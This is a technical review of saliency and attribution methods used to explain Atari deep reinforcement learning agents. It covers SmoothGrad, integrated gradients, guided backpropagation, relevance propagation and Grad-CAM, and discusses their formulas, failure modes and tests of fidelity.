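A noisy map may still be accurate. Smilkov and colleagues concede that scattered pixels may be central to a network's decision. Insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the pixels, so faint speckle across the background barely lowers a map's score if the ball and paddle still rank highest. A smooth map of the wrong object would score worse. Researchers nevertheless often choose methods for the sharpness of their maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation partly because its maps are typically sharper than gradient maps.

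### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with unstable gradients by averaging them over many noisy copies of the input. For a Q-value, the formula is

SmoothGrad(i,t) = (1/n) · Σ ∂Q(s + εₖ, a) / ∂s(i,t), with the sum over n noisy copies,

where each εₖ is a fresh set of random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. As n grows, the result approaches the gradient of a smoothed Q-value, namely the average Q-value over all noisy versions of the frame stack.

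Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking SmoothGrad maps on image classifiers with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In 2019, Nikulin and colleagues listed SmoothGrad as one of the two best saliency methods then available.

For a Q-network, the researcher has to fix the action before adding noise. Otherwise, the code might pick the action with the highest Q-value separately for each noisy copy. In a game such as Seaquest, where the action gap is tiny, noise could easily change which action that is, and the code would then average maps for different actions.

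Black backgrounds cause a more serious problem. Faint noise gets lost in the texture of a photograph, but in many Atari games a bullet or a ball is just a few bright pixels on black, and noise can produce something similar. With σ at 0.15, about 2.3 per cent of black pixels become brighter than 0.3, which puts around 160 grey specks on an all-black frame. Because each of the four frames gets its own noise, the specks also appear and vanish from one frame to the next, as fast-moving objects might. Adding the same noise to all four frames would remove this false motion but not the specks themselves.

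When SmoothGrad adds noise to a black pixel, half of the resulting values fall below zero, outside the range of real screen pixels. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps of image classifiers to such out-of-range values. Clipping them to zero makes them valid but brightens the black background on average.

Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad improved classifier maps most when the object had a uniform background, so it may well make Atari maps look cleaner. That would not show that the maps describe the network's behaviour on real frames. A simple check is to compare the original frame's Q-value with the average Q-value of the noisy copies SmoothGrad uses. If the Q-value is 50 for a Pac-Man frame and averages 20 for its noisy copies, the smoothed map mostly describes the network's behaviour on screens the agent never sees.

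### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which address a different weakness. A gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters a lot. The paper's example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Something similar could happen in a DQN if an enemy is so close that the Q-value already reflects the loss of a life. Slightly dimming the enemy might not change the Q-value, and a plain gradient map would then miss the enemy.

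The method starts from a reference image s′, often black, and gradually blends it into the real input. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG(i,t) = (s(i,t) − s′(i,t)) · ∫ ∂Q(s′ + α(s − s′), a) / ∂s(i,t) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In the example above, with x = 0 as the reference, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient (0.5) by the total change in x (2) gives x a score of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

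The scores always add up in this way. Over all pixels and frames,

Σ IG(i,t) = Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a).

The code replaces the integral with a sum over steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct difference, and they advise checking the total each time.

Each score is a contribution to the Q-value, so a researcher can add a pixel's scores across the four frames to get its total contribution. Scores with opposite signs still cancel, which hides motion, but the sum is still the pixel's total contribution. A researcher can also subtract one action's scores from another's, provided both use the same reference. The differences add up to the change in the gap between the two Q-values from the reference to the actual input.

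The reference image is harder to choose for a Q-network than for a classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores explain the whole output. A black image usually meets both conditions for a classifier, but a DQN can give a black screen any Q-value. If the real frame's Q-value is 10.4 and the black screen's is 12, the scores sum to the difference, −1.6, even though the network predicts a large reward.

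Black frames also carry information for a DQN. Zahavy and colleagues note that at the start of a game, before there are four frames to stack, the missing ones are filled with zeros. An all-black stack therefore resembles the start of a game, when most of the reward is still to come. They also found that their networks assigned the wrong values to these early states, so black is even less neutral as a starting point.

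When integrated gradients uses a black reference image, every black pixel scores zero because it does not change along the path. In Breakout, the gaps in the brick wall that let the ball through are black, so the method cannot mark them, even though the Q-value may depend heavily on them. Using the game's empty background as the reference would usefully give the unchanging border walls a score of zero, but the gaps would show up only if the reference image had bricks in their place.

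Integrated gradients do not rely on a single point, but their path passes through screens that the game cannot produce. Halfway between black and a real frame, every object has half its normal brightness, and the network's gradients there may have little to do with how it plays.

There is little evidence on how well integrated gradients work for Q-networks. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses them to divide a Q-value among several agents, which is a different task from ranking pixels. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared saliency maps for agents that control robot arms. Integrated gradients worked better with the average input as the reference than with a black image, but the researchers preferred occlusion maps, again judging by eye.

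Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring how well plain gradients work on Atari. They used plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, among other methods, to label each part of the screen with an action. In one version of their procedure, each label counts as a vote for its action, but only if that part of the screen is close enough to matter soon. Their measure, agreement, is how often the winning action matches the DQN's choice. They report that perturbation methods did significantly better than the alternatives.

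This counts against gradient methods for predicting an agent's next move, but it is not a direct test of fidelity. The researchers used their own knowledge of each game to decide which parts of the screen counted toward the prediction, and a pixel with a huge score counted the same as one with a tiny score. A map could therefore rank the pixels correctly and still give the wrong prediction. Nobody appears to have published insertion, deletion or weight-randomisation results for integrated gradients on an Atari Q-network.

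## Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation

Guided backpropagation changes one step in calculating a pixel gradient and usually gives a much cleaner map. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides the Q-value among the pixels instead of computing a derivative. In tests on image classifiers, some of these maps barely depended on what the classifier had learned.

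### The guided rule

During the backward pass, each rectifier receives a signal from the layer above. For a plain gradient, this signal is the derivative of the Q-value with respect to the rectifier's output, and the rectifier passes it on only if that output was positive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive.

Rosynski and colleagues explain the rule by saying that each unit acts as a detector for some feature of the image, and the viewer wants to see only the features it detects.

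Suppose two features in the last hidden layer are active, a ball moving left (h1) and an enemy on the left (h2), and

Q(left) = 3h1 − 2h2.

The gradient of Q(left) with respect to the ball and enemy features is (3, −2). The guided rule blocks the −2 at the enemy's rectifier, which leaves (3, 0). The map for "left" therefore shows the ball but not the enemy, although the enemy is the network's only evidence against going left. Running the guided pass on −Q(left) recovers the enemy, because the gradient of (−3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

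The guided rule also removes some evidence for the action. Suppose a feature in an earlier layer detects a wall that shields the agent, and this feature weakens h2. Strengthening the wall feature would raise Q(left), so its plain gradient is positive. But the guided rule blocks the signal at h2, so none of it reaches the wall feature through h2.

The guided rule also complicates comparisons between actions, because the map depends on whether the researcher subtracts the Q-values first or the maps afterwards. If Q(left) = 3h1 − 2h2 and Q(right) = h1 + 4h2, the plain gradient of Q(left) − Q(right) is (2, −6) in either case. With the guided rule, subtracting the maps gives (3, 0) − (1, 4) = (2, −4), while subtracting the Q-values first gives (2, 0).

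Individual pixels can still have negative scores. The backward pass goes through its last rectifier just before it reaches the first convolutional layer, so the signals entering that layer are never negative. They are then multiplied by the layer's filter weights, which can be negative. If a signal of 3 reaches a filter with weights of 0.8 on one pixel and −0.5 on its neighbour, the pixels score 2.4 and −1.5. The negative score means that brightening the pixel would weaken a filter that the guided pass counted in the action's favour, not that the pixel belongs to something that counts against the action, like the enemy in the example.

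### How a guided map can copy the image

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the weight-randomisation test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The guided maps barely changed as the researchers randomised more layers. According to Rosynski and colleagues, the paper concludes that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the input image. It compares the method to an edge detector, which needs neither a trained model nor training data.

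*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, by Nie, Zhang and Patel, proves that guided backpropagation partially recovers the input in a small convolutional network, assuming that the network has many filters and that its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

The core of the argument concerns a single patch of the image, x. A filter with weights w responds to the patch if w · x is positive, which means that its pattern overlaps with the patch. Averaging the patterns of all the random filters that respond cancels everything they don't share and leaves a picture of the patch:

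average of w over the filters with w · x > 0 ∝ x / |x|.

In a plain gradient, each filter's pattern is multiplied by a signal that is negative as often as positive, so the patterns mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, so it partially recovers the image patch regardless of which output the researcher chose to explain. The recovery is incomplete in part because dividing by the patch's magnitude, |x|, gives dim and bright patches the same strength.

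This result makes guided maps harder to interpret in Atari. An all-black patch activates no filter in such a network (ignoring biases, the constant terms that real networks add to each unit), so it stays blank on the map. In a game with a black background, the recovered image would show sprites on an empty screen, which is what many people would expect a good saliency map to look like. The proof therefore shows that a network that has learned nothing can produce a convincing map. It does not show that a trained DQN's guided maps are copies of the screen, because a trained DQN does not have random weights.

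### Guided backpropagation on Atari agents

Rosynski and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of guided backpropagation on Atari agents. They trained two kinds of value-based agent, a dueling double DQN and a recurrent version with attention and an LSTM (a layer that carries information from one time step to the next). They also trained A3C agents with and without an LSTM. The agents without an LSTM played Breakout and Seaquest, and those with one played only Seaquest. For each pairing of agent and game, they drew maps with plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and three combinations of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

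They judged all the maps by eye, overlaying them on the game screen. They called a method stable if its highlights appeared in most frames of a video, and unstable if the highlights appeared only in every fourth or fifth frame or less often. They found guided backpropagation to be the best and most stable method for every agent in both games. It also marked features that Grad-CAM missed, such as the oxygen bar in Seaquest.

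Scaling the colours separately for each frame made the highlights flicker. A single colour scale for the whole video gave smoother transitions and made the differences between the value and advantage streams easiest to see.

The results were mixed. In Breakout, the well-trained dueling agent's maps marked the paddle only faintly. For the A3C agents, the gradients of the policy output were too small to see, and in Breakout the researchers had to multiply them by 250. Of these agents' guided maps, only those of the state value could be read without this scaling.

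The value and advantage streams of the Q-learning agents gave different maps. In Breakout, the value stream responded more to where the ball was about to break through the wall, while the advantage stream responded slightly more to the paddle. In Seaquest, the dueling DQN had settled into staying at one depth and shooting left or right at whatever appeared there. The advantage map strongly marked a fish at that depth and barely marked two others elsewhere. The value map marked the empty oxygen bar, although this agent had never learned to surface for air.

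The maps also helped with debugging. An early version of the recurrent agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as many as a comparable network without the new attention design, so nothing seemed wrong from its score. But guided maps of the two streams showed that only the advantage stream had learned anything useful, while the gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic. This led the researchers to two coding errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the code merged the streams.

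In another case, an A3C agent with a bidirectional recurrent layer failed to learn, and its map was blank. The researchers computed maps from one layer at a time and found that only the first three layers were learning. Replacing the bidirectional layers with LSTMs fixed the problem. When the researchers printed the gradients from the output, the values were zero, so a plain gradient check would probably have revealed this fault too. They do not describe plain gradient maps of the faulty value stream, so it is unclear whether the guided rule was necessary to find that fault.

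### Are guided maps of Q-networks just edge detection?

Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the criticism by Adebayo and colleagues does not seem to apply to deep reinforcement learning. Their listed experiments vary the agent, game, method, layer, stream, input frame and amount of training, but do not include a weight-randomisation test, the test that prompted the criticism.

Stable highlights do not prove that a saliency map reflects what the network computes. An edge detector would also meet the researchers' definition of stability, because sprites have sharp edges in every frame. In Seaquest, it would highlight the submarine, fish and divers against the plain blue water and leave most of the background blank.

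One experiment came close to the missing test. The researchers saved the recurrent agent after 325 episodes, or about 250,000 of its roughly 13 million training steps, when three-quarters of its actions had been random. Guided gradients had already started to form around the objects on the screen. The researchers took this as a sign that the network was beginning to recognise features, but a method that copies the image would produce the same pattern. A map from the untrained network would have helped to separate the two explanations.

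Their account of the negative scores has a similar problem. They noticed that positive gradients on an object often had a ring of negative ones around them, especially in better agents. They compared this to a Laplacian filter, a standard edge detector whose simplest form multiplies a pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. They hypothesised that training creates a similar filter for whole features instead of edges. But the first-layer weights alone could produce such rings, whichever output the researcher chose to explain.

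The differences between the streams are better evidence for their conclusion. The streams share convolutional layers, so a method that only traced edges would give the same map for both, and it would mark similar fish much alike at different depths. The chaotic gradients in the faulty value stream are also hard to explain as a copy of the screen.

In Breakout, the map for the second-latest frame had positive scores at the ball's position in that frame and negative scores around the place it had since moved to. The earlier frame had no ball there for the map to copy, so the network must be comparing frames. This shows that the map depends on the filters that detect motion, but it doesn't establish that the map shows how the network values that motion.

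The guided maps of these Q-networks therefore seem to contain some learned information, but these pictures don't show how much. A map could be mostly a copy of the sprites, with a modest change in brightness that depends on the stream. One could test this directly, without training another agent, by randomising the last layer of one stream and measuring how much its map changes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

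Layer-wise relevance propagation tries to divide the Q-value among the pixels that produced it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the general rule. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its own value, Q(s,a). Each unit j then distributes its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

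Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with k running over all the inputs to unit j.

The contribution zᵢⱼ is usually the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight from i to j. The shares of each unit's relevance sum to 1, so no relevance is lost between layers and the pixel scores sum to Q(s,a).

Many versions of relevance propagation use only positive contributions. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André, 2019) applied one of these, the z⁺ rule, to dueling DQNs. The table compares the methods on the earlier example, where the ball feature is 2 and the enemy feature is 1, so Q(left) = 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4.

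| Method | Ball (h1) | Enemy (h2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance, all contributions | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Relevance, z⁺ rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Like the guided rule, the z⁺ rule removes the enemy from the map. Huber and colleagues present this as a benefit, because a map without negative scores contains no contradictory evidence. However, a viewer may need that evidence to understand why an agent preferred one action to another.

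Negative Q-values cause a worse problem. If the ball feature is at 1 and the enemy feature at 4, Q(left) = 3 − 8 = −5. The z⁺ rule assigns the whole −5 to the ball because it is the only positive contributor, even though the ball raised the Q-value. The enemy, which made the Q-value negative, gets zero. Classifier studies can often avoid this by explaining a class with a positive score, but in Pong a losing agent can have negative Q-values for every action.

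Another source of error is that Huber and colleagues leave out biases when they compute contributions, as newer versions of the method commonly do. If the output layer in the first example also added a constant 7, Q(left) would be 11, and the z⁺ rule would assign all 11 to the ball, even though the network would predict 7 of that reward whatever was on the screen. A Q-network can easily learn such a constant if most states in a game have similar values.

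For dueling networks, Huber and colleagues split the Q-value between the two streams in proportion to the state value and the amount by which the action's advantage exceeds the mean advantage. Either quantity is set to zero if it is negative. With a state value of 10 and an advantage 0.4 above the mean, the value stream receives 10 and the advantage stream 0.4. They split the Q-value this way because running the method on each stream separately would produce scores that don't add up to it. They colour the value stream's relevance red and the advantage stream's green so that readers can distinguish them, although the green may be very faint on a shared brightness scale.

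This split has the same problem with negative values. If the state value is −3 and the chosen action's advantage is 0.5, the Q-value is −2.5. The rule sets the state value's share to zero and sends the full −2.5 through the advantage stream, even though the advantage made the Q-value less negative. If both parts are negative, the rule sends nothing and the map is blank.

### A more selective version

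Huber and colleagues also wanted maps that people without a background in machine learning could read. They cite research finding that people prefer explanations that select a few causes over those that list every one. Their argmax variant applies this idea to the convolutional layers, where each unit passes all of its relevance to its largest contributor.

The variant still uses the z⁺ rule in the fully connected layers. It also uses the rule between the first convolutional layer and the pixels, because choosing a single pixel there would leave only scattered dots. The resulting map shows a few small areas in detail.

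The researchers compared the two versions by eye on dueling DQNs in three games. In Enduro, the z⁺ map marked the cars and the edges of the road, while the argmax map marked only the cars ahead of the player. In Ms. Pac-Man, the z⁺ map covered nearly everything, while the argmax map concentrated on the area around the player. In Space Invaders, the argmax map marked the aliens on the outside of the formation, the ones the player can hit.

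The Space Invaders map did not mark the obstacles that shield the player from enemy fire, so Huber and colleagues suggested that a player may not need them to play optimally. That inference is risky with this kind of map. If an alien contributes 5.1 to a unit and an obstacle contributes 4.9, the z⁺ rule divides the relevance 51 to 49, while the argmax rule assigns all of it to the alien. An object can therefore be missing from the map because its contributions were repeatedly just below the largest. Removing the obstacles from the frames and checking the Q-values would be a better test, and letting the agent play without them would be better still.

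A simpler alternative is to keep the z⁺ map and show only its highest scores. The researchers found that showing the top 42 scores in Space Invaders gave a map much like the argmax one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same cutoff removed the player from the map, so the cutoff would need adjusting for each game.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, ran the weight-randomisation test on the argmax variant, a test that was never run on the guided maps. Using DQN agents on Pac-Man and 1,000 states from a stream of play, they compared each map produced after randomisation with the original by pixel rank order, structural similarity and edge direction. They also compared the original with an inverted copy of each new map, in case randomisation had only flipped the signs, and kept the higher similarity.

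The maps depended on the learned weights, but not enough on those in the fully connected layers, which turn the features on the screen into a separate Q-value for each action. Structural similarity stayed fairly high throughout, which the researchers attributed to the many pixels that scored zero in every map. A method that is insensitive to the fully connected layers can show which features the convolutional layers respond to, but it cannot reliably show why the agent chose left over right. Huber and colleagues also conclude that the maps do not discriminate between outputs, and they add that methods that do discriminate often have other drawbacks, such as noise.

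### Why maps for different actions look alike

The Pac-Man result matches earlier findings in image classifiers. According to Huber and colleagues' benchmark of perturbation methods, Sixt and colleagues (2020) extended the weight-randomisation test to methods with modified propagation rules and found that some did not really depend on the network's parameters.

*When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, traces the problem to the repeated mixing of positive shares. Suppose every layer has two units. In each layer, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. Relevance that starts at the first unit is split 70 to 30 after one layer, 61 to 39 after two and about 58 to 42 after three. Relevance that starts at the second unit is split 40 to 60, then 52 to 48, then about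 56 to 44. After three layers the two splits are nearly the same, so the map hardly depends on where the relevance started.

In a Q-network, guided backpropagation starts from the output for one action. The method can produce almost identical maps for "left" and "right" even if the network relies on different objects to value them. The state value that all actions share also makes their maps alike, so a viewer cannot tell whether a similarity comes from the network or from the method.

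A standard DQN has only five layers of weights, far fewer than many image classifiers, which limits the mixing. Each convolutional unit also passes relevance only to its own small area of the screen, so a map can still show where the strongly activated features are. But each unit in the fully connected layer receives input from the whole screen, and the argmax variant fell short at this layer in the Pac-Man test.

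### Comparing relevance maps during training

Some questions don't require maps that differ between actions. Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation to track how a DQN's use of objects in Breakout changed during training. For each object, they divided the average relevance of its pixels by the average relevance of all pixels in the frame. This ratio can be compared across stages of training, even though the network's Q-values, and hence its total relevance, can differ greatly between them.

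Across six training runs, the ball became prominent first, then the paddle as the agent learned to aim. Towards the end of training, relevance moved to the corners of the wall, where the agent had learned to dig tunnels that let the ball bounce behind the bricks.

In their maps of a Pinball agent after long training, relevance was concentrated around a few high-scoring switches and had disappeared from the flippers. The researchers then looked at the games and saw that the agent did not use the flippers. It moved the ball to a switch by nudging the table, then kept nudging so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch and scored indefinitely. The flippers were still on the screen, so their absence from the maps is modest evidence that relevance maps do more than trace edges.

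*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops this approach and tests one of its findings on the agents' play. The researchers trained DQN, QR-DQN (which predicts a distribution of returns), A2C and PPO agents on four games. At each stage of training, they ran relevance propagation on the same 50 labelled frames and added up the relevance for each object. Since the frames never changed, any change in the results had to come from the network's weights, not the edges in the image.

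In Breakout, all four algorithms first shifted relevance from the bricks and on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' performance had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose to about 60 per cent in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed around 20 per cent in the A2C and PPO agents. The measure favours large objects because it sums relevance over pixels instead of averaging it. This may inflate the bricks' share, but it cannot explain the difference between algorithms that received the same frames.

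The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost their entire score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. The test supports what the maps indicated about which agents relied on the bricks, at least at the level of whole objects. It does not show that the maps ranked individual pixels correctly, or that relevance propagation was the best method, since plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method also revealed the heavy reliance on bricks.

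As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which together covered about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any agent. The result is some evidence against Zahavy and colleagues' suggestion that DQNs fail in Breakout because they overfit to the score, although these were different agents and the recolouring did not change the digits.

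## Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) runs the backward pass only as far as a convolutional layer, then combines that layer's feature maps into one coarse heat map. It gives each feature map a single weight for the whole screen. This suits many image classifiers, because an object's class doesn't depend on where it appears in the image, but in an Atari game the effect of a ball or an enemy on the Q-value depends on its position.

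### From feature maps to a heat map

Cogswell, Das and colleagues (2016) present Grad-CAM as suitable for many kinds of convolutional network and any differentiable output. They name reinforcement learning as one use, but they demonstrate the method on image classification, captioning and question answering. They recommend the last convolutional layer because its features are the most abstract ones that still have a position in the image.

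In a standard DQN, this layer produces 64 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions. One forward pass computes them along with the Q-values. A short backward pass then gives the derivative of the chosen Q-value with respect to each of the 3,136 numbers in the feature maps. The average of the 49 derivatives for feature map Aₖ is its weight:

αₖ = (1/49) · Σ ∂Q(s,a) / ∂Aₖ(i,j), with the sum over all positions (i,j).

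The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero:

M(i,j) = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ(i,j)), with the sum over all 64 feature maps.

Finally, the code stretches the 7 × 7 result to 84 × 84 pixels and rescales its brightness to run from 0 to 1.

The rescaling makes even very small gradients visible. Rosynski and colleagues got readable Grad-CAM maps from the policy output of A3C agents whose pixel gradients were too faint to see. But the code scales each frame separately, so brightness is not comparable between frames.

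The averaging step comes from class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that works only on classifiers that average each feature map over all positions before a single linear layer. In such a network, the derivative is the same at every position, so averaging the derivatives loses no information. A DQN has separate weights for each of the 49 positions, so the derivatives can differ between positions, and averaging discards those differences.

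### What averaging does to a Q-value

Suppose one feature map detects the ball, with an activation of 1 at the ball's position and 0 elsewhere. A ball in the three left columns of the grid raises Q(left), a ball in the three right columns lowers it, and a ball in the middle column has no effect. The table shows three invented cases, ignoring all other features. Its last column gives the activation times the derivative at the ball's own position.

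| Derivative of Q(left), left columns | Derivative, right columns | Grad-CAM weight | Ball is on the | Grad-CAM score at the ball | Score from the ball's own derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | left | 0 | +0.5 |
| +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.09 | right | +0.09 | −0.3 |
| +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.09 | left | 0 | +0.3 |

In the first case, the two halves cancel and the map is blank, although the ball is the only thing that matters. In the second, the map shows the ball as favouring a move left when it counts against one. In the third, the map omits a ball that favours going left. The weight depends mostly on the 48 positions where there is no ball, so it describes the average effect a ball would have across the screen.

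These errors follow from the formula, but how often they occur in a trained DQN is an open question. They also depend on whether the code takes the derivatives before or after the layer's rectifier. The example takes them after. Before the rectifier, the derivative is zero wherever the unit is off, so with a single ball, only the ball's position contributes to the average and there is nothing to cancel it. Derivatives could still cancel if there were two balls, or enemies on both sides of the screen.

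Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose skipping the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, as in the last column of the table:

H(i,j) = Σ ∂Q(s,a) / ∂Aₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j), with the sum over all 64 feature maps.

They prove that this marks exactly the positions that raise the output if the network has only one fully connected layer after the convolutions. A standard DQN has two, so the proof does not cover it, but a weaker property holds. As long as the same hidden units stay on, the DQN's last two layers are linear, so the scores add up to the Q-value minus a constant from the biases. But erasing an object can switch some of those units on or off, and the Q-value may then change by an amount different from the object's score.

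Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) measured the effect of averaging in image classifiers in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a classifier with three fully connected layers and permanently cut the connections from the lower part of its last convolutional grid, so the bottom 24 per cent of the image could not affect the output. The classifier still picked the right label out of 1,000 for 66.5 per cent of images, compared with 71.5 per cent for an uncut version.

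The researchers ran the test on two sets of 100 images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one in the area the network doesn't use. On a scale from 0 (nothing highlighted in that area) to 100 (nothing highlighted anywhere else), Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on one set and 21.6 on the other, while HiResCAM scored 0 on both. This is strong evidence that Grad-CAM can highlight something the network ignores, because the researchers knew for certain which pixels had no effect. The network is also closer to a DQN in its fully connected layers than a CAM-style classifier is, and the same cut would be easy to make in a DQN before training.

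HiResCAM had a different fault in this test, leaving 61 per cent of each image blank although only 24 per cent of the image had no effect. Units in the upper part of the grid also respond to pixels further down, but the map shows their scores only at their own grid positions.

People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from one classifier. For most of the 20 object classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin warn against measuring correctness by overlap with the object, because a network may rely on something else, such as the tracks to identify a train.

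### Small objects, past frames and threats

In a standard DQN, each position in the last convolutional layer depends on 36 × 36 pixels of the screen, while the ball in Breakout covers only a few. A ball near the centre lies within the receptive fields of 16 to 25 of the 49 positions. Even a correct map can therefore show only roughly where the ball is, and it may not separate the ball from a nearby brick or paddle.

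Stretching the grid also moves the highlights. Neighbouring receptive fields are 8 pixels apart, but neighbouring cells in the enlarged map are 12 pixels apart. The top-left unit's receptive field is centred 18 pixels from the top and left edges, but its cell in the enlarged map is centred only 6 pixels from them. A highlight near the border can therefore be about 12 pixels too far out in each direction. For the first convolutional layer, which has a 20 × 20 grid and smaller fields, the error is only about 2 pixels. Placing each score at the centre of its receptive field would remove this error.

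The map cannot separate the four frames either. Each filter in the first convolutional layer combines them into one number, so no later layer has a separate feature map for each frame. Rosynski and colleagues count this as an advantage. In Breakout, their Grad-CAM maps for a dueling double DQN showed a trail of the ball's earlier positions that let a viewer see its direction. However, the map does not identify which frame each position came from, so the viewer has to work out the order of the positions from the game.

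Dropping negative values causes a more serious loss. Grad-CAM drops them because negative regions of a photograph probably belong to other classes, such as the cat in a picture where the target is "dog". In the Grad-CAM paper's experiments, keeping these regions made the maps worse at locating the object. In a Q-network, however, an enemy that threatens the agent can lower the Q-value of every action, so it may be missing from every action's map.

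The Grad-CAM paper also describes a version that reverses the sign of the gradients to find regions that count against a class. On a Q-network, this recovers the threats. All the weights change sign, so the reversed map shows the positions that the original map dropped for having negative values. A researcher can show the two maps in different colours. A position where a useful object and a threat cancel out would still be blank in both.

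### Grad-CAM on A3C agents

In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata applied Grad-CAM to A3C agents on Pong, BeamRider and Seaquest. They used the chosen action's score before the softmax as the target. They replaced the final rectifier with an exponential linear unit, which compresses negative values into the range from −1 to 0 instead of setting them to zero. The network received a single 84 × 84 frame, which avoided the problem of merged frames.

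One of the researchers played an episode of each game. For Pong and BeamRider, they fed selected frames from these episodes to a fully trained agent and a partly trained one. This let them compare the two agents on identical screens, though the agents might never have reached those screens in their own play.

In Pong, the partly trained agent's map followed the ball, and the agent moved up to meet it. The fully trained agent had found a shot that won every point, and it retreated to a corner after hitting it. In BeamRider, a space shooter, both agents' maps marked approaching enemies, but the better agent's map marked them more strongly. In one sequence, the better agent's map moved to a second enemy when the agent's shot was about to hit the first. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent may have known the shot would hit, but they did not test this, for example by removing the shot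 from the frame.

Another BeamRider result fits poorly with the idea that the maps explain actions. The agents fired all their torpedoes at the start of each level instead of saving them for the boss. When the researchers kept the torpedoes unused, the fully trained agent chose an action that fires a torpedo in 219 of 300 frames, but its map concentrated on the torpedo display even in frames where it chose other actions. The display may well have affected the agent's preferences, but the highlight alone is not enough to tell which action the agent favoured.

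The Seaquest agent never learned to surface for air, and its map did not mark the oxygen bar. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent had not connected the bar with the end of the game. The map is not reliable evidence for this, because Grad-CAM also did not mark the bar for Rosynski and colleagues' recurrent Q-learning agent, which did surface when its oxygen ran out.

Weitkamp and colleagues also report maps they could not easily interpret. In one Pong frame, the map lightly covered the whole field except the ball. In BeamRider, some highlights surrounded the agent and the enemies without covering them. The researchers thought the agent might be calculating paths or safe positions, but an agent that receives one frame at a time would need some form of memory to calculate a path.

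The exponential linear unit offers a simpler explanation. If the ball lowers the chosen action's score, its position gets a negative value, while empty positions stay near zero. After the code rescales the map from 0 to 1, the empty positions are brighter than the ball. This follows from the formula, but nobody has checked whether it caused these maps.

Joo and Kim (2019), in *Visualization of deep reinforcement learning using Grad-CAM*, used Grad-CAM to show where a well-trained agent focuses when it acts. According to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022), they applied it to A3C agents on a range of Atari games and found that the maps became more similar as the agents trained. According to the same review, Joo and Kim expected the maps to help experts more than the general public.

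Joo and Kim's later paper, *Determining the Possibility of Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Grad-CAM* (2020), gives reason for caution. They trained an A3C agent on the shooting game Demon Attack, then fed it 1,000 screens from each of four other games. They compared the Grad-CAM maps with the objects on those screens, using a similarity score where 1 means identical images. The scores were 0.62 for Phoenix, 0.46 for Pong, 0.32 for Space Invaders and 0.17 for Seaquest.

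Joo and Kim wanted to predict how well the agent's convolutional layers would work in a new game. They report that transfer worked better in the games with higher scores, which makes the maps useful for that purpose. But an agent trained only on Demon Attack has no sensible basis for choosing one action over another in Pong. If its map still highlights objects there, highlighting objects in Demon Attack is weak evidence that those objects explain the agent's moves.

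### Grad-CAM on Q-learning agents

In Rosynski and colleagues' visual comparison, Grad-CAM was fairly stable from frame to frame and highlighted the paddle in Breakout better than guided backpropagation. But it did not highlight the place in the wall where the ball was about to break through, and in Seaquest it highlighted neither the oxygen bar nor the divers the agent had collected.

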